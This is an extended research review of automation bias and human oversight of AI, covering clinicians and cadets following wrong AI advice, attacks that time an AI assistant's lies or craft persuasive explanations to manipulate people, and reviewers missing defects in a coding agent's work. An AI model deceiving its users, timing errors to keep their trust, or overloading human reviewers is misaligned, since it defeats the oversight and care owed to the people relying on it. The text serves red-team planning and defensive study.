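Feedback during the task may not be enough either. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject an AI's recommendation in each of 21 short cases. Eleven recommendations were deliberately wrong. After every answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and gained or lost points. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of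 748), even though they rated them less trustworthy than the right ones by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. They also rejected 16.5 per cent of the right recommendations. In the joint error formula, *c* was 0.5 and *h* was 0.165. If those rates held for a better AI, these clinicians would improve on its accuracy only if it was wrong in more than about a quarter of cases.

This pilot study recruited participants through an online panel and did not verify their licences. It had no group without feedback, so its results don't show how much the feedback helped.

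### Is the AI to blame, or any wrong advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that the Qazi result may show the effect of wrong information from any source, rather than automation bias. Doctors might also score lower after hearing a confident wrong answer from a colleague or reading one in a bad reference book. The trial can't rule this out, because both groups had ChatGPT and differed only in whether its recommendations contained planted errors.

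To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give two groups the same wrong advice, telling one that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a human expert. They would do the same with right advice. If wrong advice lowered doctors' scores by 14 points under either label, the AI label would not have added to the harm. If it lowered them by 14 points under the AI label and nine under the human one, five points would be due to the source. Another group, given no advice, would show whether doctors did worse with wrong advice than on their own.

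Gaube, Suresh and colleagues made most of this comparison in *Do as AI say* (2021), four years before the Qazi trial. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

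Radiologists were about 40 per cent more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were about 38 per cent more accurate. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had given it, but they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong.

Two cases with wrong advice per person are too few to separate sceptical doctors from gullible ones, as Gaube and colleagues do. Among the radiologists, 28 per cent got both cases right and almost as many got both wrong, but about a quarter would fall into each group if every radiologist had an even chance on each case. The figures give a *c* of about 0.5 for the radiologists and 0.38 for the other physicians.

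Other comparisons of advice labeled as human or AI have had mixed results. In the same group's 2023 follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct, and physicians were more accurate when they thought it came from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) calls the question unsettled, noting earlier automation research in which people penalized a machine expert more than a human one for the same error rate. The label's effects are small and inconsistent compared with the effect of the advice being wrong.

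That supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, at least for short written advice about an image. It does not settle the question for chatbots, because changing a label does not reproduce what may make them persuasive, such as fluent reasoning on every case and answers to every follow-up question. The X-ray study also had no group without advice.

The operator's mistake does the same harm whichever explanation is right, but the fix depends on which one it is. If people follow any confident advice, training dispatchers to doubt the aid would leave them just as exposed to a caller posing as the shift manager.

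### Mistakes people would have made anyway

An operator who gives the same wrong answer as the AI has not necessarily copied it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often physicians and an AI assistant gave the same wrong answer in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant listened to every consultation and proposed diagnoses, but the physicians saw its proposals in only some of them. The researchers did not plant the assistant's errors.

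When the assistant was wrong and the physicians could see its suggestion, their first diagnosis matched the error in 55.8 per cent of cases, after statistical adjustment. When they could not see it, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 38.8 per cent. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for about 17 points, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Overall, the physicians did better with the assistant, listing the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations, compared with 62.3 per cent without it. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The physicians without it also had no other reference material, which favours the assistant in the comparison.

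Many experiments count every answer that matches the AI's error as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 study of radiology trainees, uses this rule. On difficult cases, it will count some people who would have been wrong without the AI's help.

### People who resisted the errors

Military cadets did much better in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After answering, they usually received a recommendation that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

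On the easier images, where cadets could check the answer against a guide, they had an 8.3 per cent chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer, as estimated by a statistical model, compared with 18.2 per cent for young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. The researchers think that military and AI training may explain the gap, but they could not test this. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice images right while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The gap in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

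Labelling the adviser as human or AI again made no significant difference to the cadets. They changed their answers nearly twice as often, though, when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But in this experiment, well-tested advisers were wrong as often as untested ones, so the description did not help cadets judge the advice. An attacker who corrupts a system with a good test record would benefit from the same trust.

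The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials. That would be severe under-reliance, but the figure is probably misleading. It represents 229 rejections in 516 trials, and only about half of those trials contained correct advice, so if the figure were accurate, cadets would have rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes cadets whose first answer was already correct and who had nothing to change.

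Dermatologists also resisted wrong advice, but mainly because they mostly ignored the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and not because they recognised its errors. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Those who started out right kept their answer against wrong advice 85.6 per cent of the time, while those who started out wrong took the AI's right answer only 10 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point with the AI's advice.

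In both studies, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. The pathologists tested by Rosbach and colleagues also answered first, and they gave up a correct estimate only about 7 per cent of the time. In the experiments with mammograms and X-rays, people saw the advice along with the case and did far worse. Answering first may protect people, but the studies also differ in task, participants and how they count errors. Two of these three figures cover only people who had already got the case right, who are the least likely to be misled.

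It is uncertain whether expertise protects people from wrong AI advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had little reason to check the advice. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also reports that experts and people confident in their own ability follow wrong advice less often. But Gaube and colleagues found nothing about individual physicians, including their years of experience, that predicted who would be misled. Morey, Rayo and Woods reached the same view after five years of tests and add that familiarity with AI tools does not predict it either. A dispatch centre can't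 assume that its most senior crew will catch wrong rankings from the aid until it has tested that crew on them.

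## Does an attacker who studies people do more damage than a faulty AI?

An attacker who studies people probably does more damage than a faulty AI, although no experiment has yet measured how much more. In the tests with doctors, nurses and cadets, researchers did not tailor the wrong advice to the person who would read it. An attacker can choose when the AI is wrong and make the error look right.

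Suppose, using invented figures, that the dispatch centre's aid misranks 10 of 100 urgent calls. Half of the callers describe the emergency plainly, and dispatchers correct 90 per cent of the aid's errors on those calls. The other half are vague, and dispatchers correct 30 per cent of the errors on theirs. If five errors fall on each kind of call, about four get through. If an attacker causes all ten on vague calls, seven get through. The aid makes ten errors in both cases, but *c*, the share of its errors that dispatchers correct, drops from 0.6 to 0.3.

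This comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because ordinary faults aren't spread evenly across cases. Berger and colleagues found that AI and people tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If eight of the ten ordinary faults were on vague calls, nearly six would get through, and the attacker's advantage would shrink from three calls to about one.

### Altered mammograms

Early researchers attacked the model and tested people separately. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained one model to detect breast cancer and others to alter mammograms, adding cancerous-looking tissue to normal images and removing it from cancerous ones. The alterations changed the diagnostic model's answer on 251 (69.1 per cent) of the 363 images it had first classified correctly. It missed 42 of 44 cancers when the cancerous-looking tissue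 was removed and reported cancer in 209 of 319 normal images when it was added.

Five breast-imaging specialists then labelled a set of images, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. They spotted between 29 and 71 per cent of the altered images. Experience did not obviously help, since the radiologist with 14 years in the field spotted the fewest. After they studied 100 altered images beside their originals, two spotted clearly more, two changed little, and the least experienced reader's rate fell from 44 to 27 per cent.

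Even the best reader would struggle in a clinic. She spotted 71 per cent of the altered images but also rejected 6 per cent of the genuine ones. If one image in 1,000 were altered, she would reject about 60 genuine images while looking for it.

The readers judged only whether an image was real. They made no diagnosis and did not see the model's, so the experiment gives no value for *c*. The fake images also differ from the usual adversarial example, in which the change is too small to see. Zhou and colleagues point out that a radiologist may catch that kind of attack because the model's answer contradicts the visible image. Here the image itself was fake, and a model that reported cancer was arguably reading it correctly. Radiologists would need separate evidence, such as the patient's earlier scans, to find the error.

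Zhou and colleagues wanted later studies to test how altered images affect radiologists' own diagnoses. Research on fooling models grew quickly, but very little of it involved people. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They filtered the papers by keyword and automated text comparison before checking by hand, so they may have missed some, but even a few dozen more would leave the share well under 1 per cent.

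### When to be wrong

An attacker who causes too many visible errors loses influence because people stop listening to the AI. In Fan and colleagues' mathematical model of this limit, a simulated person follows the AI until an error pushes trust below a threshold, then decides alone until trust recovers. The AI is right 80 per cent of the time without an attack, and the person is right 90 per cent of the time.

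Applying their formulas to ten decisions shows how much the timing of attacks matters. One attack on the first decision leads to 1.9 wrong decisions on average, since the person then ignores the AI and does better alone. One attack on the last decision leads to 2.8. Attacking the last two decisions leads to 2.7, no more than attacking only the last, because the person has stopped listening to the AI by the tenth. If the attacks fall on the first and last decisions and the person distrusts the AI only until the fourth, the average is 3.3.

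The formula for a single early attack assumes that trust never returns, but the formula for two separated attacks assumes that it does. If trust returns after the fourth decision in both, the single early attack causes 2.5 wrong decisions instead of 1.9, and waiting until the end has a smaller advantage.

The advantage also depends on people being more accurate than the AI. In the dispatch centre's invented surge, the aid alone misranks 5 per cent of calls and unaided dispatchers misrank 12 per cent. At those rates, if distrust lasts, one early attack leads to 2.08 wrong decisions in ten and one late attack to 1.45, because after the early attack dispatchers abandon a tool that is more accurate than they are.

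### A hostile teammate

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker of this kind on 75 university students. They played 25 rounds of trivia in 25 teams of three, each with an AI assistant. In each round, the players answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, so its score depended on whom it trusted. The players then learned the correct answer.

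For ten rounds the assistant was right 75 per cent of the time. For the remaining 15 it tried to lower the team's score without the players' knowledge. Before each answer, a planning program used a model of the players' trust to estimate whether the truth or a lie would do more harm over the coming rounds. A lie might lower the team's score now but make the players less willing to believe the next one. When the assistant lied, it agreed with the player who had the best record, if that player was wrong.

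The researchers tried two models of trust. One came from psychology and treated a player's trust as a random draw from a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1:

trust ~ Beta(1 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ, 1 + *w*_f*n*_f)

Here *n*ₛ and *n*_f are the numbers of right and wrong answers the player has seen, and *w*ₛ and *w*_f are how strongly the player reacts to each. If both weights are 1, eight right answers and two wrong ones give an average trust of 9/12, or 0.75. If wrong answers count three times as much, the same record gives 9/16, or about 0.56. The other model was a small neural network trained on the teams' behaviour, which took only the last five rounds as input.

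The neural network predicted the players better and harmed them more. The 13 teams that faced it scored significantly lower than in the rounds without an attack (p < 0.01). The 12 teams that faced the psychological model also scored lower, but that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The 2025 version of *Learning to Lie* describes the psychological model as a poor predictor of how players divided their points, worse than assuming equal shares. The abstract of the retitled 2026 version describes it more favorably, as not "too far behind".

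Players facing the neural network gave the assistant's answers fewer points as the rounds went on, but the network had already done much of its harm. They also did not learn to rely more on their best player.

It is hard to tell how much of the harm came from studying the players. The experiment compared rounds with an assistant that was right 75 per cent of the time and rounds with one that was free to be wrong more often. No team had an assistant that made as many errors as the second one without choosing when to make them. The gap between the two attackers (p < 0.05) suggests that an attacker with a better model of people does more damage, but the two may also have lied at different rates.

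The researchers then gave the players' job of dividing points to language models. They could replay the recorded games because the attacker had reacted to who was right, not to how the players divided their points. Over all 25 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the human teams, and GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini did slightly worse. The attack lowered every model's score. The two that reason step by step, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the most, mainly because they had been doing best before it started. All four models are now old, so their scores are a weak guide to current ones. Language models may be more useful as observers. In a follow-up on the same games, *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) found that o3 could tell hostile from helpful ten-round stretches 82 per cent of the time from the players' chat, answers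 and points.

Musaffar and colleagues believe their attack would be "largely ineffective in real-world scenarios". It needs prompt, accurate information about who was right, which a trivia game supplies after every round. In real work, that information may be late, ambiguous or missing. However, they also suggest that an attack could do more harm where people get no immediate feedback, because people would take longer to notice it. Both could be true, since an attacker without feedback can't tune the timing of lies, but even a crude lie may go unnoticed for longer.

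The staff who run an exercise at a dispatch centre know the right answer to every simulated call. A red team that used those answers to tune its attack would overstate the threat, because a real gang would not have them.

### Explanations built to win trust

An attacker can also leave an AI's wrong answer unchanged and make the explanation for it more convincing. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested this in *When AI Persuades* with 205 people from a US university and an online work platform. Each person saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right. The other 30 were wrong, with explanations that a language model had written to sound convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

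About 65 per cent of the trust ratings rested mainly on the explanation. Among these, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. People who relied on what they already knew distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, with average trust of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all ratings, average trust was about 0.37 points higher for right answers.

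Difficulty and subject made a large difference:

| Questions | Average trust, wrong answer | Average trust, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. Fan and colleagues think people defer to a persuasive explanation when they can't check it.

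Explanations that cited sources or statistics earned more trust than those that did not in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone usually worked better than flattery or sympathy. With the most effective combination of features, wrong answers scored 0.91 points higher than right ones. That difference is probably overstated, because the design had 126 combinations with an average of about 49 ratings of wrong answers each, and the highest of so many noisy averages will be high partly by luck.

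Participants without a bachelor's degree lowered their trust by only 0.19 points when the answer was wrong, compared with 0.56 for those with one. People aged 18 to 24 lowered theirs by 0.14. Fan and colleagues also list people with strong initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, because they rated wrong answers higher than any other group did. But these people rated right answers much higher than wrong ones (5.78 compared with 4.61). In Woods's terms, they had a lenient response criterion but good sensitivity.

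Average trust fell slowly, from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions. Whether the previous answer had been right did not significantly affect the next trust rating. In their general attitude to AI, 10.1 per cent of participants moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral" and 10.9 per cent moved the other way.

Ratings in the study also fell after longer streaks of detected attacks. The next rating averaged 4.1 after one detected attack and close to 2 after ten in a row. The researchers counted an attack as detected whenever someone rated an answer 3 or lower, so a person who distrusted every answer from the start would have ten "detections" in a row and then give another low rating. The drop may therefore reflect which people reach a long streak more than any loss of trust caused by the streak.

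The participants rated trust but made no decisions with consequences, and they were not professionals in the subjects tested. The study also did not directly compare each persuasive explanation with a plain explanation of the same wrong answer, which would have shown how much the persuasion added.

Li and Yin came closer to that comparison in their 2024 paper, *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They recorded how 42 to 80 people per task used an AI's predictions and explanations to judge whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. They trained a model to predict those people's decisions, then used it to adjust the explanations to push new participants towards decisions biased against particular groups, such as women in the income task.

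In a test with more than 900 people, some saw the adjusted explanations and others saw explanations from two standard methods, but everybody saw the same predictions for the same case. The adjusted explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair, and people generally noticed nothing odd about them. The technique worked even though its model of human behaviour predicted people's decisions correctly only 65 to 79 per cent of the time. When the researchers used the same technique to help people, decisions improved in most of the tasks.

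### Attacks that make people distrust good advice

An attacker may want operators to stop using a system that works. In the 2023 study *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, Lu, Li and colleagues asked 225 people to identify birds with help from an AI that was normally 96 per cent accurate. Each person identified 16 birds, and the researchers made the AI misread five of the images. They chose the five at random for some participants. For others, they used an earlier group's answers to predict which birds most people identify with confidence, and chose from those. Everyone then identified ten more birds, and the AI was right about all of them.

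People who had seen the AI fail on easy birds followed its correct advice less often than people who had seen it fail on random ones (p = 0.031). They also reported less trust, though the difference was borderline (p = 0.07). It made no significant difference whether the AI gave any wrong species or the least similar one.

The choice of birds had a small effect, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the AI. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often people switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. The experiment had no group without attacks, so it does not show how much the five errors reduced reliance overall.

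An attacker who wants people to accept a wrong answer should choose cases they are unsure about, while one who wants to discredit the AI should choose cases they are sure about. In the dispatch centre, the second attacker would make the aid rank a few obvious emergencies last. Suppose the crews then overturn 10 per cent of its correct rankings instead of 2 per cent, and catch 60 per cent of its errors in a surge instead of 30 per cent. If the aid is wrong on 5 per cent of calls, the joint error rate rises from 5.4 to 11.5 per cent. The attacker could stop after those few calls, and the damage would continue until the crews trusted the aid again. These rates are invented, and the small effect Lu and colleagues found suggests a real change in *h* might be smaller.

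Lu and colleagues also designed an attacker that estimates a person's hidden level of trust from their choices and attacks only when it expects the gain to outweigh a penalty for attacking. They tested it only on simulated people. When the penalty was low, it did about as well as attacking every time, and when the penalty was high, it did about as well as never attacking. In between, it beat every fixed strategy, including attacking half the cases at random. In the main test, though, the simulated people followed the same kind of model that the attacker used to predict them. The attacker also beat the fixed strategies when the researchers replaced these people with a mixture of sceptical and trusting ones, but they had invented that behaviour too.

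### What an equal-error test would need

None of these experiments compares an adaptive attacker with ordinary faults at equal error rates. Lu and colleagues kept the number of errors equal in a study with real participants, but they chose the targets in advance and measured later reliance, not wrong decisions during the attack. Li and Yin kept the AI's predictions the same, but changed the explanations and measured fairness. Musaffar and colleagues tested an attacker that adapted to real teams, but had no matched comparison group.

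A direct test could pair each attacked team with another team whose assistant makes the same number of errors, but on the questions that an unattacked AI gets wrong. A third group of teams could receive an exact replay of the assistant's errors from an attacked team's session. If the replay did as much harm as the live attacker, then adapting to the particular team added nothing, and a red team could prepare one good sequence of errors and use it on every team.

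If studying people made as small a difference as the choice of birds did in Lu and colleagues' experiment, such a test would need about 180 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Researchers could recruit that many individuals to work at screens, but the dispatch centre has only 12 crews.

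## What do time pressure, fatigue and floods of approval requests change?

The dispatch example assumed that the share of the aid's errors that dispatchers correct falls from 60 to 30 per cent in a surge. Experiments with time limits mostly support a drop, but the closest measurement found a smaller one. In experiments on fatigue, however, sleepy operators checked the automation more than rested ones did. Researchers know much less about people who approve an AI agent's actions hour after hour.

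### Deciding against the clock

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked 316 people to play doctors treating sick aliens. Players had to work out the best medicine for each alien from a list of symptoms and a set of rules. An AI suggested the best medicine in 60 per cent of cases, an acceptable but inferior one in 20 per cent, and a wrong one in 20 per cent. Everyone had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible. Some players also saw a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien and turned red at zero. This put them under pressure, but they could keep working on the alien after the timer ran out.

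A player earned full marks for the best medicine and half marks for the acceptable one, so the AI alone would score 70 per cent. The last column gives the share of the AI's inferior or wrong suggestions that players followed.

| | Timer | Seconds per alien | Score | Followed flawed advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 86 | 66% | – |
| No AI | Yes | 44 | 51% | – |
| AI's advice shown with the puzzle | No | 76 | 77% | 41% |
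| AI's advice shown with the puzzle | Yes | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| AI's advice shown after the player's own answer | No | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| AI's advice shown after the player's own answer | Yes | 55 | 76% | 44% |

When players saw the advice together with the puzzle, the timer cut *c*, the share of the AI's errors that people correct, from 0.59 to 0.41 (p = 0.008). In the dispatch example, if *c* fell by 0.18 instead of 0.3, the extra harm from combining the attack with the surge would be 6.3 percentage points instead of 10.5. When players answered before seeing the advice, the timer had a smaller effect, which the researchers call marginal.

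An earlier experiment by the same team found no clear effect. In it, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks. Those who saw the advice with the puzzle followed flawed suggestions 51 per cent of the time without the timer and 56 per cent with it (p = 0.13). People who had worked against the clock kept hurrying afterwards, which narrowed the gap. The dispatch exercise has the same weakness. Its plan balances the order of the runs, but a crew that has just worked through a surge may keep hurrying at normal load, which would make the surge look less harmful than it is. The planners could avoid this by comparing only each crew's first run, but that would leave two crews per condition.

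Time pressure can also improve performance. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task using an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. In related work by Rice and Keller, people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while hurried people followed it and did at least as well as the aid. Tunstall and Rice (2013) describe that result in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* and report that the benefit was smaller when the targets were easy to find.

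In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) looked for the same benefit in luggage screening, giving participants either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. When the aid gave its advice first, time pressure hurt everyone's performance, but when the advice came after the person's own inspection, it hurt only the people who had no aid.

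Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, studied a task closer to military supervision, in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. People given 12 seconds to decide caught fewer wrong recommendations than people given 25. By contrast, in a 2023 experiment by Cao and others, which Swaroop and colleagues discuss, people first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer. Cutting the time for revision usually made them rely on the AI less.

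Most of these findings would make sense if hurried people tend to keep whichever answer is already in front of them, which is the AI's if it arrives first and their own if they have already committed to one. The dispatch aid ranks the queue before any dispatcher has looked at it, so a surge should make dispatchers rely on it more.

### Why hurried people lean on the aid

The simplest explanation is that checking takes time. If a dispatcher needs 40 seconds to replay a recording and has only 20, she cannot check it, however alert she is. If so, pressure should increase reliance only slightly where checking is quick, which fits the finding that pressure matters less for easy targets.

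A second explanation is limited attention. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that demanding conditions use up mental capacity, so people decide whether to rely on a system by intuition instead of deliberation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* similarly links complacency to competition between tasks. If this is right, a stressed operator may miss a warning she had time to read, and lapses should appear first in whatever she regards as a side task.

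It may also be sensible for people to rely more on the aid when rushed, if they know that haste makes them perform worse but does not affect the AI. In the alien experiment, players without AI scored 66 per cent when unhurried and 51 per cent against the timer, while the AI scored 70 per cent in both conditions. Players who ignored the AI therefore scored about four points lower than it on average when unhurried, and 19 points lower when hurried.

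If people made this trade well, hurried operators would rely more on good aids but not on bad ones. The luggage screeners are evidence against this, because most of them would have done better by simply obeying the aid, hurried or not. The drone experiment is weaker evidence. Time pressure lowered performance with an unreliable aid, but hurried people also had less time to find the targets themselves, and this alone could have lowered their results.

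Training may help an operator whose attention has narrowed, and a longer time limit may help one who cannot finish a check. Neither does much for an operator who relies on the aid because its record justifies doing so, and an attacker who makes the aid fail in a few chosen cases barely changes that record.

### Tired operators who check more

In an experiment in Berlin, people checked an automated aid's work more diligently when they were short of sleep. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in which valves sometimes leaked and sensors sometimes failed. The aid named the cause of each fault, and students could confirm its diagnosis by opening the relevant readings before they ordered a repair. The researchers had warned them to do so because the aid was reliable but not perfect.

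Each student worked two sessions a week apart, one by day and one from four to eight in the morning after more than 20 hours awake. The aid diagnosed 36 faults correctly across the two sessions, then got one wrong near the end of the second. Half the students met that error by day and half at night. Seven of the 16 who met it by day followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the 16 who met it at night, short of sleep. At night, students also took longer to check each diagnosis (22.7 seconds instead of 19.6) and opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent by day.

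At night, however, they reported more effort and were slower to respond to a side task, which was confirming a communication link when prompted. When the researchers took the aid away, students whose aid had also carried out the repairs had more trouble finding faults themselves at night than by day. A likely explanation is that tired people know they are tired, so they concentrate on what they take to be their main job and give the rest less attention. The students also had time to do this, since faults came only about six times in 40 minutes.

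Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, used the same simulator to test whether time of day alone has this effect. They tested 49 people at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without keeping anyone awake beforehand. The morning group checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often, especially in the run where the aid first gave wrong advice. They also took more diagnostic steps on that fault than they had when the advice was right, while the afternoon group treated right and wrong advice the same.

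The extra checking did not lead to better repairs. On average, people got 17 per cent of their repairs right for that fault, compared with 89 per cent when the aid's advice was right, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Checking more often therefore does not guarantee a higher *c*, which depends on whether people understand what they see. Clegg and colleagues also gave the same people a separate task, in which the early group noticed 64 per cent of the red warning lights and the afternoon group 85 per cent. This difference appeared only while a harder task competed for their attention.

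In the dispatch centre at two in the morning, the main job is the caller on the line, and the calls lower in the queue are closer to a side task. A red team that tested tired crews only on the call they were handling might conclude that fatigue does no harm. It should also plant errors in the calls nobody is working on yet. Neither simulator experiment tested fatigue together with a flood of urgent work. A dispatcher in the eleventh hour of her shift may want to check more but be unable to because nineteen callers are waiting.

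### Busy, confident and wrong

Supervising an AI agent creates a different kind of load from a dispatcher's task of judging a suggestion. The supervisor judges work that the agent has already done or is about to do, and there can be a lot of it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent that edited the code directly. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the rest, it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants could read, run and fix the code themselves, and could question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

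People missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had not been idle, as the researchers' reconstruction of each task shows:

| How far participants got | Tasks with a hidden defect |
|---|---|
| Started the task | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
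| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest drop was from cases where people checked something to cases where they checked something relevant. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work would not reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, people produced evidence that revealed the defect but misread it.

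An exercise that only counts checks will therefore overrate its crews. The dispatch team planned to log how often a dispatcher opens a transcript, but a dispatcher can open every transcript and read only the address, so observers also need to record what the dispatcher was looking for. Time on task may also mislead. People who fixed a hidden defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task and those who missed it spent 5.8, but some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect rather than finding it.

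After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second round they fixed 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They checked no more often than before, but more of their checks targeted the requirements, and they interpreted the evidence better. Their average confidence barely changed. More experienced programmers caught more defects (57 per cent for self-described advanced programmers, 17 per cent for beginners), but experience with AI agents made no difference.

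A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but a single success afterwards may have been enough to undo that. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may be mostly luck.

The overall miss rate of 61 per cent depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since success ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth more effort. The six tasks were too short to show how people perform in the fourth hour of a shift. Because the agent never had to ask for permission, Dissanayake and colleagues measured how well people review finished work, not how they respond to a stream of approval requests.

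### Attention as a budget

The usual safeguard for an agent that can delete files or publish software is an approval gate. Software called a guard scores each action for risk, lets the low-risk ones through and *escalates* the others, so the agent waits while a person decides. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that escalating more actions can make the system less safe, because each request leaves the person with less attention for the next.

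Turan's paper includes no measurements of people. Turan labelled 125 actions, many chosen to be hard, as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Turan then tested a guard that applied simple rules and had a language model score the risk of any action the rules could not settle. To let no dangerous action through, the guard had to escalate nearly all the safe ones too. Turan also asked a language model to label the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less.

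The human reviewer exists only as an assumed formula, in which the chance of judging the request correctly depends on ℓ, the number of requests reviewed so far:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can decide without error. Each further request lowers the chance of a correct decision by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of deciding the 45th request correctly and a 20 per cent chance of deciding the 65th correctly.

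If the guard escalates every action to this reviewer, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42 per cent if it escalates 64 per cent of actions. The best escalation rate lies between the extremes, because the guard itself lets dangerous actions through if it escalates too few and wears the reviewer out if it escalates too many. With a reviewer capacity of 50, the best rate rises to 72 per cent.

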